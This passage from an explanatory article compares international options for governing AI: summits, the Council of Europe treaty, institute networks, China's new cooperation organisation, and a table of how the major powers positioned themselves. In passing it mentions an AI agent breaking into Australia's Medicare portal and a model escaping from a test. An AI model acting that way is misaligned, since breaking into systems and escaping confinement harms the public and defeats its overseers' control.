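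In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an agency closer to the International Civil Aviation Organization than to the IAEA. It would check whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, and national regulators would oversee the developers. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from countries that failed the check, and would not sell those countries advanced chips. This model suits an industry of private companies better than the IAEA's does, and members could impose the penalties without the Security Council. The penalties would still be hard to use against the United States, since few countries could stop buying American software.

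### Clubs in the West and in Shanghai

A club of countries can start without waiting for its opponents, and it may still influence them. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no treaty, but non-members change their laws to stay off its blacklist because banks avoid the countries on it. An AI club would need similar leverage over non-members, such as the ability to cut off their access to chips or customers. No existing AI club has used such a threat.

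**The Council of Europe convention.** The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada followed in February 2025, but the treaty binds only signatories that ratify it. China has not signed, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022. The parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may choose how to apply this to private companies. The treaty exempts national security and most research, so it would do little about an internal model that escaped from a test. It requires reports to a conference of the parties but provides for no international inspectors.

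**The G7 process.** In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they follow it, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without checking them. The United States, Britain, Canada and the EU take part. China has never belonged to the G7, and the other members excluded Russia in 2014.

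**The network of institutes.** The AI safety institutes and similar offices of ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU, formed a network in November 2024. They run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. In their first exercise, they found that small differences in test setup could change a model's score, which matters for any treaty that would rely on test results. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and Britain now coordinates it. China and Russia are not members. The institutes can still test Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, without asking Beijing, but they can't see what Chinese companies don't release.

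China describes its new World AI Cooperation Organization as open to the world and faithful to the UN Charter, but its membership is so far limited. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Arab48's report on the founding (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union are not among the named founders. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) promises cooperation and "healthy, orderly development" but does not mention inspectors or penalties.

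The Western groups are better at testing, while China's offers poorer countries more of what they ask for, such as training and a founding member's vote. If the two sides develop separate standards, a government that wants few restrictions could join whichever side has fewer requirements. Companies might then have to satisfy two sets of rules, neither of which covers all the leading developers.

### Leaving it to national governments

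The Trump administration would leave regulation to each country. Voters can remove a government that makes bad rules, but not an international agency. Countries could also try different approaches and copy the ones that work.

Letting each country set its own rules works reasonably well for chatbots or hiring software, because a country can regulate what people use inside its borders, but it works badly when the harm comes from abroad. Australian voters had no say over how OpenAI ran the agent that broke into their Medicare portal. Under this approach, the countries with the leading developers would in effect decide how much risk everyone else takes.

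### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have also held a series of AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, was about the safety of the most advanced AI. China and the United States both signed its declaration, accepting that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, ministers went further and promised in a statement to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of models evading human oversight. China attended but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies, one of them the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, separately promised to publish safety frameworks.

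The Paris summit in February 2025 was mostly about investment and access. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It promotes wider access to AI and relies on voluntary cooperation, so endorsing it committed governments to very little.

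The table shows these texts alongside the UN votes. The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, so its column shows how its member countries voted there. UN press releases give the totals but not every country's vote, and press reports fill some of the gaps.

| Text or vote | US | China | EU | UK | Canada | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
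| Assembly resolutions of March 2024, July 2024 and August 2025 | No vote called | No vote called | No vote called | No vote called | No vote called | No vote called |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Council of Europe convention, from 2024 | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Committee vote on military AI, 2024 | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | Against |
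| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Not signed |
| Members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | For | For | For | For | For |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed, by press accounts |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a founder | Founder | Not a founder | Not a founder | Not a founder | Founder |
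| Russia's resolution in committee, November 2026 | Objected | For | Objected | Probably against | Probably against | For |

Canada and the EU have joined almost every international initiative except the Chinese and Russian ones. China signs broad texts and supports the UN, but did not join the Seoul statement, which came closest to naming capabilities that should worry governments. The United States under Trump has endorsed a declaration that creates no institution and opposed a UN panel that only writes reports. The only texts all six have agreed on require almost nothing of them.

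### Who has to take part

A smaller group can begin with work that doesn't need a rival's consent. The institutes already compare tests, and they could also agree on a single form for incident reports and warn any country whose systems an agent has entered. The EU, Britain and Canada together have roughly 560 million people. Without setting up a new organisation, they could recognise each other's audits and require one for every frontier model on sale, a rule developers would find hard to ignore.

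For now, a limit on frontier training needs few countries besides the United States and China. Other governments would have to help with parts of it, especially Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have so much of the chip supply chain. But if the computation needed to train a dangerous model kept falling, a deal between two countries would not last, because companies elsewhere could eventually train one. The two governments would then need an organization like the International Atomic Energy Agency to bring in other countries, which would be easier to persuade if the United States and China had already accepted inspectors themselves.

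Rules about what people do with existing models need the most countries to join, because a group making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid could work from any country that doesn't enforce them, perhaps with a model it downloaded for free. A rule on nuclear launches needs only the countries with nuclear weapons, which include Russia but not Canada.

Outside the UN, the G20 is the main forum that includes all six governments. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the members to accept his four guardrails. The G20 works by consensus, so he will need both Trump and Putin to agree. Even then, the text won't bind them, and the G20 has no inspectors or courts to enforce it.
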